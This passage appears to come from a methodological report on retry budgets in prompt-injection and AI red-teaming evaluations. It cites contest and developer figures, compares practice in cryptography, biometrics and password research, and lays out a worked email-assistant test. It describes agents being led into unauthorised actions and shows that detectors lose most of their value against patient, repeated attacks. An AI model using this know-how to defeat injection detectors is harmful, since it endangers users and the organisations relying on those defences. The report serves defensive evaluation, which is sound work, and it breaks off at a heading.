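With one attempt, the detector appears to prevent two thirds of successful attacks, but with 64 attempts it prevents only a tenth. The 64-attempt figure is relevant for a patient attacker who can observe the agent, and the one-attempt figure for someone who plants one fixed text and never sees the result. The detector also made the agent less reliable for ordinary users, lowering its completion rate on pages without an injection from 97.85% to 91.21%.

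An average number of attempts can leave out as much information as a success rate. *BrowseSafe++* reports a mean of 9.73 attempts without the detector and 16.98 with it, counting every failed campaign as 64. These means depend on the cap, because with a limit of 128 each failure would have counted as 128. Excluding failed campaigns gives means of 6.0 and 8.1, but this makes the detector look much less useful because it leaves out the campaigns the detector defeated.

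Counting all attempts, the attacker made 10.4 attempts per success without the detector and 20.2 with it, so the detector roughly doubled that number. Of the available measures, this one is closest to the attacker's effort.

### Attempts before the first success in a contest

The same problem arises on a larger scale in *LLMail-Inject*, for which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest. Teams sent emails to a simulated AI email assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised message. The attackers were people, but the results show how widely the number of attempts can vary between attackers facing the same defence.

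The teams knew which kind of defence they faced. They could not see the assistant's reply, but after each submission they learned which stages of the attack had worked, such as getting past the detector. Failed submissions carried no penalty, so only the eight-week duration and each team's patience limited retries. In this main phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, an average of about 1,270 per team, and fewer than 1% succeeded.

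Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many submissions a team made before its first success against each of three detectors. The detectors were a text classifier, a language model prompted to judge whether an email contained an attack, and TaskTracker, which looks at a model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from the user's task.

| Defence | Mean submissions before first success | Standard deviation | Teams that succeeded at the data-theft level |
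|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 519 | 44% |
| Language-model judge | 506 | 948 | 32% |

The first two numeric columns are averages over all four contest levels. The last column covers only the level where teams had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from the mean. For the text classifier it is almost five times the mean, and since submission counts can't be negative, a few teams must have needed far more submissions than the mean. For example, if 29 teams each made 10 submissions before succeeding and one made 2,400, the mean would be 90 and the standard deviation 429, very close to the published values. In that example, a service that blocked attackers after 50 failures because the average attacker needs 89 submissions would stop only one of the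 30 teams.

The contest data could have a less extreme distribution, but we can't tell from the means alone. The median and the share of teams that had succeeded after 10, 100 and 1,000 submissions would be more useful.

Some of the spread may arise because teams often perfected an attack on one level and then reused it on others, where it might work almost at once. Against the text classifier, the mean was 157 submissions at the first level and between 46 and 55 at the other three. Reuse would produce this pattern if most teams started at the first level, although GPT-4o-mini was also hardest to attack there. Averaging over the levels, as Abdelnabi and colleagues do, reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

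### Attackers who never succeed

The means in the contest include only teams that eventually succeeded, so they leave out a team that gave up after 2,000 submissions and make every defence look weaker than it was. The effect is probably largest for the strongest defence. At the data-theft level, 40% of teams never beat the text classifier and 68% never beat the language-model judge.

Counting such a team as needing 2,000 submissions would also be wrong, because it might have needed 2,001 or might never have succeeded. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*, meaning that we know only that the true value exceeds some number. A campaign stopped by an evaluator's cap is also censored.

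The usual remedy is to work out the chance of success in stages, counting only the attackers who are still trying at each stage. Suppose 30 of 100 teams succeed within 50 submissions and another 40 then give up. Of the remaining 30, 15 succeed within the next 50 submissions. If the teams that gave up would have done as well as those that continued, the chance of success within 100 submissions is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. If they would all have failed, it is 45%.

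The true figure probably lies between the two, because teams making no progress are more likely to give up. An AI attacker with a fixed cap avoids this problem because it makes every allowed attempt, however badly it is doing. All its failures are censored at the same point, so the success rate at any smaller cap can be calculated by counting the runs that succeeded within that cap.

### Success by number of attempts in developers' reports

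AI developers describe their safety tests in *system cards*, which they publish with new models. Some of Anthropic's cards give success rates for prompt injection at several budgets. In early 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer that publishes such numbers.

The earliest figure below comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, the coding results for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the comparison at 15 attempts and the browser result.

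| Model | Conditions | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, thinking on, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
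| | The same, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The rates of 63%, 78.6% and 2.0% do not form a trend, because they come from different tests with caps of 100, 200 and 15 respectively. Opus 4.8's 5.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% can be compared fairly, because the test and the cap were the same. A result of zero in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even if those scenarios are typical of real use.

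Success against Opus 4.5 grew more slowly than the basic retry formula predicts, probably because the attack scenarios differed in difficulty. The success rate was 33.6% after ten attempts, compared with a predicted 38%, and 63% after 100 attempts, compared with a predicted 99%. For the same reason, the 7.03% per-attempt success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding could mean a success rate anywhere from 7% to 66% after 15 independent attempts.

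Safeguards outside the model complicate the comparison further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says its injection tests reproduce a fallback used in the company's products. When a classifier blocks a request, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. An attacker who retries may therefore face two models in one campaign, and the success rate applies to the whole product.

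### What one unit of budget contains

A clearly stated number of attempts can leave out a much larger search. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran four independent searches for injections and tried each resulting injection six times on the target. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

Against GPT-5, the paper's best attack succeeded in 4.7% of trials, and 30% of the combinations had at least one success. The paper labels the second figure as success within N = 4 attempts, where an attempt is a whole search with its evaluation. At an average success rate of 4.7%, four single trials per combination could have produced a success in at most 19% of combinations, so the 30% must also include successes from the repeated trials, up to 24 per combination. These trial counts exclude the queries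 made during the searches.

A second version of the attack wrote a separate injection for each combination, while the first looked for wording that would work on many. The second version had almost the same success rate per trial, 4.5%, but succeeded at least once on only about 14% of combinations. An evaluator who reported only the rate per trial would have missed this difference.

The budget's unit also affects comparisons between methods. Hofer and colleagues tested TAP, in which a language model proposes and refines injections, against the gradient-based method GCG. On the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of trials and GCG in 23.0%. One GCG search examined 204,800 candidates, roughly 2,000 times as many as a TAP search could, but took only 2.5 times as long (1.5 hours against 0.6). Giving both methods the same number of candidates would be pointless, because a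 GCG candidate takes little computation while a TAP candidate needs several calls to large models.

Giving attackers equal numbers of attempts can also favour an expensive one. The version of TAP that looks for widely usable wording succeeded in 4.7% of trials against GPT-5 when GPT-5 wrote the injections, and in 0.4% when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them. The cost per success is the cost of a search divided by the number of successes it yields, so GPT-5-mini would be better value only if its searches cost less than about a twelfth as much.

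### Which limit binds a real attacker

The best unit is the one that runs out first for the attacker whom the test is meant to represent.

| Unit | When it is the binding limit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The target counts failures and blocks the attacker | Practice on other systems |
| Queries | The service limits how often anyone can call it | Computing on the attacker's own machines |
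| Tokens | The attacker's main expense is running its model | Price differences between models |
| Time | The target changes, or the service imposes waits | The number of attackers working in parallel |
| Money | The attacker can buy accounts and computing freely | Skill and access that are not for sale |
| Accounts | The service checks identities | The attempts allowed on each account |

Several limits usually apply together, and the smallest caps the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker has $200, ten accounts and one week. Each attempt costs 40 cents and takes ten minutes, and the service locks an account after 30 failures. The money would pay for 500 attempts and the week would allow about 1,000, but the accounts allow only 300. A test of this attacker should stop at 300 attempts, even if the attacker had twice as much money.

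Retry budgets for prompt injection need more care, because the attacker does not decide when a victim's agent reads the planted text. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker also learns from a review of the agent's actions, and an outsider could rarely observe those actions on a victim's computer. An attacker could get that information by subscribing to the same agent and rehearsing on it. The 64 attempts then represent rehearsals, limited only by money and time, and the victim may see only the final version.

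An attempt is hard to define for an AI agent that breaks into a computer network, because the agent may run thousands of commands, most of which fail harmlessly, before it reaches its goal or stops. Setting the budget in tokens avoids the need to decide which commands count as attempts, but the evaluator must still specify whether the agent uses those tokens in one long run or several fresh ones.

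Suppose 20% of runs succeed within 10 million tokens. At least one of three independent runs of that length would then succeed 49% of the time. One run of 30 million tokens is better only if more than 49% of such runs succeed. A long run lets the agent build on passwords and access it has already gained, while a fresh run lets it abandon a mistaken plan.

The comparison also depends on memory and resets. If the agent keeps notes between runs, the three runs are no longer independent. If the evaluator restores the network each time, the agent loses its access and the defender loses any trace of the intrusion, though both would normally persist in a real network.

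### Choosing a cap when success is still rising

Many attack success curves have no clear point at which they level off. Attackers in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues were still gaining successes at their fifteenth attempt, and Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to its own attacks kept falling between 150 and 320 attempts. Waiting for a curve to flatten is a poor way to set the retry budget, because a flat stretch may mean only that this particular attacker has no new approaches to try.

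If the attacker's resources are known, they determine the cap. Otherwise, an evaluator can ask when a further attempt stops being worthwhile. If a success is worth V to the attacker, an attempt costs c, and the next attempt succeeds with probability h, continuing pays as long as

h × V > c

With the detector in place, the attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded on 69.63% of tasks within 16 attempts and 84.18% within 64. Attempts 17 to 64 had an average chance of success of about 1.3% each, so continuing was worthwhile if a success was worth more to the attacker than about 75 attempts. Stealing a company's payroll would probably be worth that much, but posting one spam message would not.

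An attacker with many interchangeable targets should give up sooner. In the same test, the first 16 attempts on each task produced 713 successes, at 10 to 13 attempts per success. The next 48 produced 149 more, at over 50 attempts per success, because the 162 tasks that never succeeded used all their remaining attempts. Moving to a new target after 16 failures would have been much more efficient. A cap of 16 therefore suits a test of bulk attacks, and a cap of 64 or more suits a test of an attacker who wants one particular result.

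An evaluation can apply a large cap to only a sample of the tasks that remain unbroken after the early attempts. In that test, 311 tasks were still unbroken after 16 attempts. Continuing with a random 100 of them would have saved about two thirds of the later attempts. About 48 of the 100 would be expected to be broken by attempt 64, which gives an estimate that 84% of all tasks would be broken by then, with a margin of about three percentage points.

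When the curve is still rising at the cap, the final figure is a lower bound on what the same attacker could achieve with more attempts. The recent success rate suggests how much higher it might go. If the chance of success per attempt in the guarded test stayed at or below 1.3%, another 64 attempts would raise success from 84% to at most about 93%. Success could exceed that if the attacker found a new strategy that worked on many of the remaining tasks.

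## How does established security testing treat repeated attempts?

Evaluators of AI attacks mostly choose their own caps on attempts, which makes their results hard to compare. Older branches of security have faced the same choice for decades. Cryptographers define security in terms of the attacker's memory and permitted queries. Testers of fingerprint and face recognition use a standard unit of testing that can include several attempts. Password researchers count guesses, and penetration testers usually limit time.

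### Security games in cryptography

Cryptographers define security through a *game* between a challenger and an adversary. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, compared several such definitions. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The basic game has four steps:

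1. The challenger creates the keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length and saves any notes it wants to keep.
3. The challenger picks one of the two messages at random and sends back an encrypted copy, the *challenge*.
4. Using its notes, the adversary guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

A random guess is right half the time, so the score is the adversary's *advantage*:

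Advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

An adversary that guesses correctly 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. A scheme is secure if every adversary with a feasible running time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks extremely fast as the keys get longer.

Every version of the game lets the attacker keep notes, which serve as its memory. Because an attacker can ignore its notes, a scheme that is secure against an attacker with memory is also secure against one without it, but the reverse does not follow.

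Attack models differ in the feedback the adversary receives. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, the adversary can submit encrypted messages and receive the decrypted text. In the weaker form, CCA1, it can do this only before it sees the challenge ciphertext. In the stronger form, CCA2, it can also do so afterwards, but cannot submit the challenge ciphertext itself.

Bellare and colleagues call CCA1 "non-adaptive", meaning only that the adversary's queries cannot depend on the challenge. The adversary can still choose each query based on earlier answers. AI researchers already use the word in two other ways.

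A construction from the proofs of Bellare and colleagues shows how much this permission matters. It takes a scheme that is secure under CCA1 and builds a new one that encrypts every message twice, first as it is and then with every bit flipped, and joins the two ciphertexts. The recipient decrypts the first half and ignores the second. Bellare and colleagues prove that the new scheme is still secure under CCA1.

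Under CCA2, the adversary can break the scheme with a single query. It swaps the two halves of the challenge, which produces a different encrypted message that it may submit for decryption. The decryption is the original message with every bit flipped, so the adversary can read the message and always guesses correctly. No feasible number of queries before the challenge would have achieved this.

The game can also limit the adversary to q queries. Phan and Pointcheval (2004) set separate limits of i queries before the challenge and j after it. They found that no number of extra queries in one period can make up for a missing query in the other. If CCA2-secure encryption exists, some scheme withstands five queries after the challenge but fails against six.

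An AI evaluation similarly separates practice from the test itself, so a budget of "100 queries" is incomplete unless the evaluator says whether the attacker may use them during practice, during the test, or both.

Bellare and colleagues acknowledge that these games can look artificial, since few real attackers could decrypt every message except the one they want. But they point out that a similar situation arises when two parties use encryption to agree on a temporary key. They also cite Bleichenbacher, who showed that a popular encryption scheme fails even the CCA1 definition and that this causes problems in a widely used protocol.

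A cryptographic proof covers every feasible adversary within the stated rules, usually on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. AI evaluators can state their rules just as exactly, but they can't offer the same guarantee, because their results cover only the attackers they ran.

### Attempts and transactions in biometrics

A phone that fails to recognise a finger usually lets the user try again, so a tester must decide whether to count each touch or the final decision. The international standard ISO/IEC *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) counts the final decision, defining the *false accept rate* as the share of verification transactions with a false claim of identity that the system wrongly accepts.

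The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, certifies products using its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). In a *verification attempt*, a person claims an identity and presents a finger or face for comparison. A *verification transaction* consists of one or more attempts and ends when the system accepts or rejects the claim. The vendor sets the maximum number of attempts, and a transaction should last no longer than 30 seconds, so it is in effect a short campaign with a fixed retry budget.

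Suppose a stranger's finger has a 0.1% chance of matching the owner's on each attempt, and a transaction allows three attempts. The basic retry formula gives a false accept rate of 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%, per transaction. If the phone allows five transactions before it requires a PIN, the stranger has 15 attempts and a 1.5% chance of getting in. All three figures describe the same sensor. The last two are probably too high, because some strangers' fingers resemble the owner's more than others do.

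The FIDO Alliance uses the same formula for phones that accept several fingers. If the false accept rate for one finger is 1 in 50,000, a vendor can allow five fingers and stay just within the limit of 1 in 10,000.

The false accept rate measures how often a system accepts an impostor who presents their own finger or face without trying to imitate the real user. The FIDO Alliance warns that the rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, and ISO/IEC excludes deliberate attackers from its standard.

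A separate test covers *presentation attacks*, in which someone presents a fake, such as a copy of the owner's fingerprint. The laboratory chooses 14 kinds of fake, makes one of each kind for each of 15 people, and runs ten transactions with every fake. That gives 150 transactions per kind and 2,100 in all. In each transaction, the tester keeps presenting the fake until it matches or the allowed attempts run out. If the sensor cannot read the fake, the transaction counts in the total as a failed attack.

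At the stricter certification levels, the system may accept each kind of fake in at most 7% of transactions, or 10 out of 150. The laboratory should switch off any limit on repeated transactions during the test. The FIDO Alliance requires systems that check a face against an identity document to allow no more than five transactions in real use.

An attacker's chance of succeeding within five transactions depends on how those ten successes were spread across the 15 fakes. If one fake worked all ten times and the others never worked, an attacker with a randomly chosen fake would succeed 6.7% of the time, however often they retried. If every fake had the same chance of working in each transaction, the attacker would succeed 29% of the time. The certification threshold doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the laboratory could do so from its log.

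Some systems update their stored fingerprint or face data after each successful login. The FIDO Alliance lets such a system learn from its owner first, but also requires the laboratory to turn the updates off before testing. The test therefore measures the recognition system in a fixed state, without lockouts or further learning.

The attacker adapts mainly before the test. The laboratory must tailor four of the 14 kinds of fake to the technology under test, but the procedure has no step for redesigning a fake after it fails. The vendor also receives the methods for making the fakes well in advance. A pass is good evidence that the system resists the tested attacks, but weaker evidence that it resists someone who keeps improving a fake at home.

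### Guessing passwords online and offline

A password guesser needs to remember only a list of popular passwords and which of them it has already tried on the account. Without a record of past guesses, an attacker who always chose the most popular untried password would keep submitting the same one.

Bonneau, in *The science of guessing* (2012), studied the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users. The collection program scrambled each password with a secret key, which the team destroyed before the analysis. This let Bonneau count how many people shared a password without seeing it.

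The best strategy is to guess passwords from the most to the least common. If p₁ is the share of users with the most common password, p₂ the share with the second most common, and so on, then

Success@k = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k

The probabilities can be added because each failed guess rules out one password. The second measure is the smallest number of guesses per account needed to break a chosen share of accounts. The table gives both measures, with most values converted from Bonneau's results in bits.

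| Guesses per account | Share of accounts broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | About 7% |
| 55,000 | 25% |
| 2.1 million | 50% |
| 106 million | 75% |

Bonneau's conclusion gives the share for ten guesses as "around 1%", which is a loose rounding, since the most common password alone accounts for 1.08%. The last two rows depend on a statistical model of rare passwords. A formal test rejected an exact fit, but estimates from much smaller samples agreed to within about a factor of two.

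The top of the table describes *online guessing*, in which the attacker must submit each guess to the service. The service's limit on guesses ends the campaign. Bonneau uses ten guesses as a benchmark, while NIST's current guidelines allow up to 100 consecutive failed attempts. The lower rows describe *offline guessing*, in which the attacker has stolen the file of scrambled passwords and checks guesses on their own computers. A lockout on the website has no effect there, because only time and computing power limit the number of guesses.

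Similarly, an attacker can rehearse freely on a downloaded copy of an open-weight AI model, but may get only a few attempts at a company's live service. Unlike a stolen password file, the copy may not match the live service.

Even a strict limit on online guesses per account lets an attacker try many accounts. Ten guesses at each of a million accounts would break into about 18,000 of them, although any particular account has a 98% chance of staying secure.

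Bonneau also shows why the average number of guesses needed to break an account can be a useless measure of effort. In another set of 32 million leaked passwords, just over 20 appeared to be long random strings. Those few alone raise the average to at least 2¹⁰⁶, although an attacker could break half of all accounts with at most a few million guesses each.

A better average assumes that the attacker gives up on an account after a set number of guesses. To break half the Yahoo accounts, an attacker would have to allow up to 2.1 million guesses per account, but would make about 1.2 million on average because guessing stops once an account is broken. Nearly nine tenths of those guesses would go to accounts that the attacker never breaks.

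Password lists transfer well between targets. With 1,000 guesses per account, a list made from French speakers' passwords would break into 10.0% of French speakers' accounts. A worldwide list would break into 5.0%, and even a Vietnamese list, the worst match in the study, would break into 2.1%. Attacks on AI models often transfer less well, as the replays by Jain and colleagues showed.

These measures assume an ideal attacker who knows exactly how common every password is. This avoids a problem familiar from AI evaluations, where a weak attacker makes the target look strong. Bonneau describes two studies of the same leaked passwords, three years apart, in which the later team was about a hundred times more efficient because it chose a better word list. AI evaluators cannot calculate an ideal attacker's success in this way, because nobody has a complete list of possible attacks with the probability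 that each will work.

### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

In a penetration test, people with permission try to break into an organisation's systems. According to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, this differs from a real attack mainly because testers have limited time, while attackers can take as long as they need. Testers also tend to avoid methods that might disrupt the organisation's systems, a constraint attackers don't have.

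The organisation and the testers agree on these limits beforehand in the *rules of engagement*, which NIST (2008) defines as detailed guidelines and constraints on how the test will be carried out. These rules partly serve the purpose of a retry budget, but they usually restrict actions and hours rather than the number of attempts.

NIST's guide also covers cases where the same people test a network from outside and from inside. They usually do the outside test first, so that they don't start it with knowledge of the network that a real outsider would lack. This order serves as a reset rule, because an evaluator cannot erase a human tester's memory.

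*Red-team exercises* imitate a particular kind of attacker over a longer period. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), from the European Central Bank (ECB), sets a standard for such exercises at financial firms. The testers use intelligence about real threats and attack live production systems, so they face the firm's actual monitoring and staff. Significant EU banks must undergo such tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The ECB can change that interval (ECB, 2025).

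The active phase of a test lasts at least twelve weeks, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on *purple teaming*, in which testers and defenders work together. During those weeks, the testers keep everything they learn, and so do any defenders who notice them. If the exercise cannot otherwise continue, its leaders can suspend the covert test and complete the twelve weeks with purple teaming.

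Testers can also get help when they are stuck. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test plans divides each scenario into entering the firm's systems, moving through them to the goal, and getting out. For every expected route, the plan lists possible "leg-ups" from the organisers, with deadlines for providing them. For example, a tester who has failed to steal a password by the deadline might receive a working account.

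Leg-ups let evaluators test the later stages of an attack when few attempts would reach them, a problem that also affects tests of AI agents. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of reaching the goal, then a 60% chance of getting out with the data. The overall chance is 3%, so 20 full campaigns would all fail more than half the time. The evaluator would also learn little about the later stages, because only about two of the 20 campaigns would get inside. Leg-ups allow the evaluator to start 20 campaigns at each stage instead. Multiplying the stage results gives a fair overall estimate only if an attacker who is given access does as well as one who had to win it.

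Within ten weeks of the end of the active phase, testers and defenders review the exercise together. They can discuss other steps the testers might have taken, how the defenders might have responded, and anything the exercise could not cover. The ECB made this joint work, called purple teaming, mandatory in its 2025 update. The exercise is a single campaign by one team, so it can show that a weakness exists but cannot give a success rate. The review partly compensates for this small sample.

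### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The evaluation method for the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, measures the effort an attack requires by scoring it on five factors and adding up the points. A higher total means the attack requires a more capable or better-resourced attacker. The right-hand column below gives the closest equivalent for an AI attacker.

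| Factor | What it covers | Equivalent for an AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find a weakness and exploit it | Running time, including practice |
| Expertise | Skill in the technology and in attack methods | The attacking model and the program around it |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, restricted or secret design information | What the attacker knows about the defence |
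| Window of opportunity | How much access to the target the attack needs | Attempts, sessions and accounts |
| Equipment | Standard, specialised or custom-made tools | Computing power and software tools |

The window of opportunity is the factor most similar to a retry budget. An attack that needs long or repeated access to the target is harder to carry out and more likely to be noticed. Time and access are scored separately because an attack may take months to prepare but need only brief contact with the target, and a score for access alone would miss that preparation.

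The points do not translate directly into a success rate, and their relative weights may not suit AI-based attacks. A company can shorten the elapsed time by running many copies of an attacking model at once, and it can buy expertise by paying for more tokens. A scale designed around human specialists could therefore overstate the difficulty of some attacks.

### Comparison with AI red-teaming

In AI red-teaming, evaluators attack an AI system to find out how it fails. The rules for red-teaming vary far more than those of the older tests.

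| Test | Attacker's memory | Limit on attempts | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption game | Notes, always allowed | Running time or number of queries | Decrypted messages, if the rules allow them | Proof of security, or an attack |
| Biometric false accepts | None needed | Attempts per transaction | None used | Share of transactions accepted |
| Biometric presentation attacks | Mainly preparation before the test | Ten transactions per fake | Accepted, rejected or unreadable | Share of transactions accepted |
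| Online password guessing | Popular passwords and failed guesses | The service's limit | Right or wrong | Share of accounts broken |
| Offline password guessing | Popular passwords and failed guesses | Time and computing power | Right or wrong | Guesses needed to break a given share |
| Red-team exercise | Everything learned during the exercise | Weeks of work and agreed rules | Whatever the testers observe, plus leg-ups | Weaknesses found |
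| AI red-teaming | From none to lessons from earlier targets | From one attempt to 250,000 queries | From a pass/fail bit to a full reply with a score | Share of attempts or of campaigns |

AI evaluators could adopt a standard unit like the biometric transaction. For a chatbot, this unit might be everything one account can do before the service blocks it. Services with different limits could then report comparable figures, as phones that allow different numbers of attempts per transaction already do. The FIDO Alliance's reporting rules would also help, because they require the laboratory to state what happens after a user fails every attempt and to log preparatory attempts as well as those in the formal test.

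Password research suggests reporting both the success rate at a given budget and the budget needed for a given success rate. Some AI developers already publish success rates at several budgets, which gives readers part of the second measure.

The older fields could also learn from AI red-teaming. Biometric laboratories could add a test in which the attacker improves a fake after each rejection, up to a fixed number of revisions. They could also report the attacker's success rate over five transactions where that is the limit in real use.

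Organisers of red-team exercises could have AI attackers repeat a scenario many times on a copy of the network, restoring the copy to the same state before each run. They could then compare attackers with and without notes from earlier runs, which they cannot do with a human team. The copy would lack the firm's real staff and daily activity, so these runs could supplement an exercise on live systems but not replace it.

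### Uses of a fixed test set

Biometric testers calculate false accept rates by comparing each person's recorded samples with everyone else's stored fingerprint or face. With 245 people and five transactions each, this gives 298,900 comparisons without further visits to the laboratory. The method works because an impostor who makes no effort to imitate someone else would not change anything after a rejection. A recording of a deliberate attacker is less informative, since the attacker might have responded to a rejection by trying something else.

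A fixed list of attacks on an AI system is still useful for *regression checks*, which test whether an update has brought back an old weakness, and for comparing two versions of the same system. Because replays can fail by chance, the evaluator should send each attack several times. Even if the weakness remains, an attack that works on two thirds of replays will fail three times in a row about 4% of the time.

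If the new version blocks more of the attacks on the list, this may be only because its developers trained it on the same list.

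## How should such an evaluation be run and reported?

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to read supplier emails and update its accounts. The company wants to know how often an AI attacker could get the assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own. The table shows one way to test this, with invented results.

| Choice | Setting in the example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | The supplier's account number in the payments database changes to the attacker's |
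| Attempt | One email and everything the assistant does in response |
| Retry budget | 20 emails per campaign |
| Feedback | The assistant's reply, which is all an outside sender would see |
| Attacker memory | All earlier emails and replies in the campaign, or none |
| Defender's state | Fresh: the program restores the assistant's mailbox and notes before every email. Stateful: the assistant keeps them until the campaign ends |
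| Reset rule | Both sides lose their records at the end of each campaign |

Two memory settings and two kinds of defender give four *arms*, or groups of campaigns run under the same conditions. Each arm has 84 campaigns, two in each of 42 situations, such as an overdue invoice or a new contact person at the supplier. The attacking model, its budget and the situations are the same in every arm. The memoryless attacker's instructions should call for varied emails, since 20 near-copies of one email would make it unfairly weak.

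The arms should run side by side, with their campaigns in random order. If the company ran one arm in March and another in April, an update to either model between the two runs could look like an effect of memory. Success rates on the first email provide a further check, because neither attacker has any history yet and the rates should differ only by chance. A clear gap would mean that the arms differ in something other than memory.

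The program saves every email, reply, database change and verdict in order, along with failed calls, running time and tokens. Saving only the verdicts would make it impossible to correct a scoring rule later. Jain and colleagues had this problem when they replayed successful attacks, because they had not kept the target models' responses. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend saving the scores and decisions that ended each search.

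### The campaign as the unit of analysis

The four arms could produce up to 6,720 emails, but the evaluator has only 336 campaigns to analyse. Emails in the same campaign are not independent, because an attacker with memory bases each one on the last. Treating them as independent would make the results look far more precise than they are.

Counting by email also gives failed campaigns more weight. If one campaign succeeds with its first email and another sends 20 emails without success, the success rate is 50% by campaign but 1 in 21, or 4.8%, by email.

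Campaigns that share a situation can also have similar outcomes. If the outcomes of two campaigns in the same situation have a correlation of 0.2, and each situation has m campaigns, the 84 campaigns estimate the overall success rate as precisely as 84 / (1 + 0.2 × (m − 1)) independent ones would. That is 70 for two campaigns in each of 42 situations, but only 38 for seven in each of 12. The comparison between arms loses less precision, because every arm faces the same situations.

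*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual statistical corrections for grouped data understate uncertainty when there are few groups, and that pilot studies are usually too small to measure the correlation within groups well. Adding new situations is therefore safer than adding campaigns to the same few situations.

### A survival curve for unfinished campaigns

A *survival curve* shows the share of campaigns in which the defence still holds after each attempt. Subtracting that share from one gives the share in which the attacker has succeeded so far. The table gives invented results for the fresh assistant. In the arm with memory, a fault in the program that stores the attacker's history cut off ten campaigns after the fifth email and six more after the tenth.

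| Emails | Campaigns running at the start | Successes | Cut off by the fault | Success so far, with memory | Success so far, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 84 | 14 | 10 | 17% | 7% |
| 6–10 | 60 | 9 | 6 | 29% | 12% |
| 11–15 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 37% | 17% |
| 16–20 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 43% | 20% |

The attacker with memory succeeded in 32 of its 84 campaigns. Counting the 16 interrupted campaigns as failures gives a success rate of 38%, which is too low because some of them might have succeeded later. Leaving them out gives 32/68, or 47%, which is too high because the fault could only interrupt campaigns that had not yet succeeded.

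The standard solution is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains for patients who leave a medical study early. It is the same stage-by-stage calculation as for contest teams that give up. Here the defence survives all four stages with probability

(1 − 14/84) × (1 − 9/60) × (1 − 5/45) × (1 − 4/40) = 57%

so the attacker's success rate is 43%. This assumes that the interrupted campaigns would have done as well as the others, which is reasonable for a random fault. Without the assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 38%, if all 16 would have failed, to 57%, if all would have succeeded.

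Because the program saved every attempt, the evaluator could also resume the interrupted campaigns where they stopped. Restarting them from the first email would bias the result upwards, since only campaigns that had already failed several times would get a fresh start.

The curve on the graph steps up at each success and has a small mark wherever a campaign ends early. The number of campaigns still running should be shown below the graph, because the right-hand end of the curve may be based on very few. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*, a guide for cancer researchers, suggests ending the graph where fewer than five cases remain in any group.

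Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied this method to AI agents. Their attacker tried up to ten strategies per task, each with up to ten messages, and they plotted the share of tasks on which it had succeeded after each strategy. They also added up these shares to get a single number, which is higher when the attacker succeeds earlier. If two attackers both succeed on half the tasks, one always with its first strategy and the other always with its tenth, their totals are 5.0 and 0.5. Totals are comparable only if the maximum number of strategies is the same.

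How to count a campaign depends on why it ended. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a campaign stops early if the attacking model refuses twice in a row to write a message. Refusing is part of that attacker's behaviour, so a test of how dangerous the attacker is should count the campaign as a failed attack. In a test of the defender, the refusal is weak evidence of how a more willing attacker would have done.

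Crashes of the defending program are a separate case. In the open competition run by Jain and colleagues, the original records counted all 838 campaigns with such a crash as wins for the attacker. Excluding these campaigns lowers the overall success rate from 23.2% to 19.6% and narrows the gap between the best and worst defences from 45 percentage points to 27, which means much of the apparent difference in security was a difference in reliability.

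### Intervals and sample size

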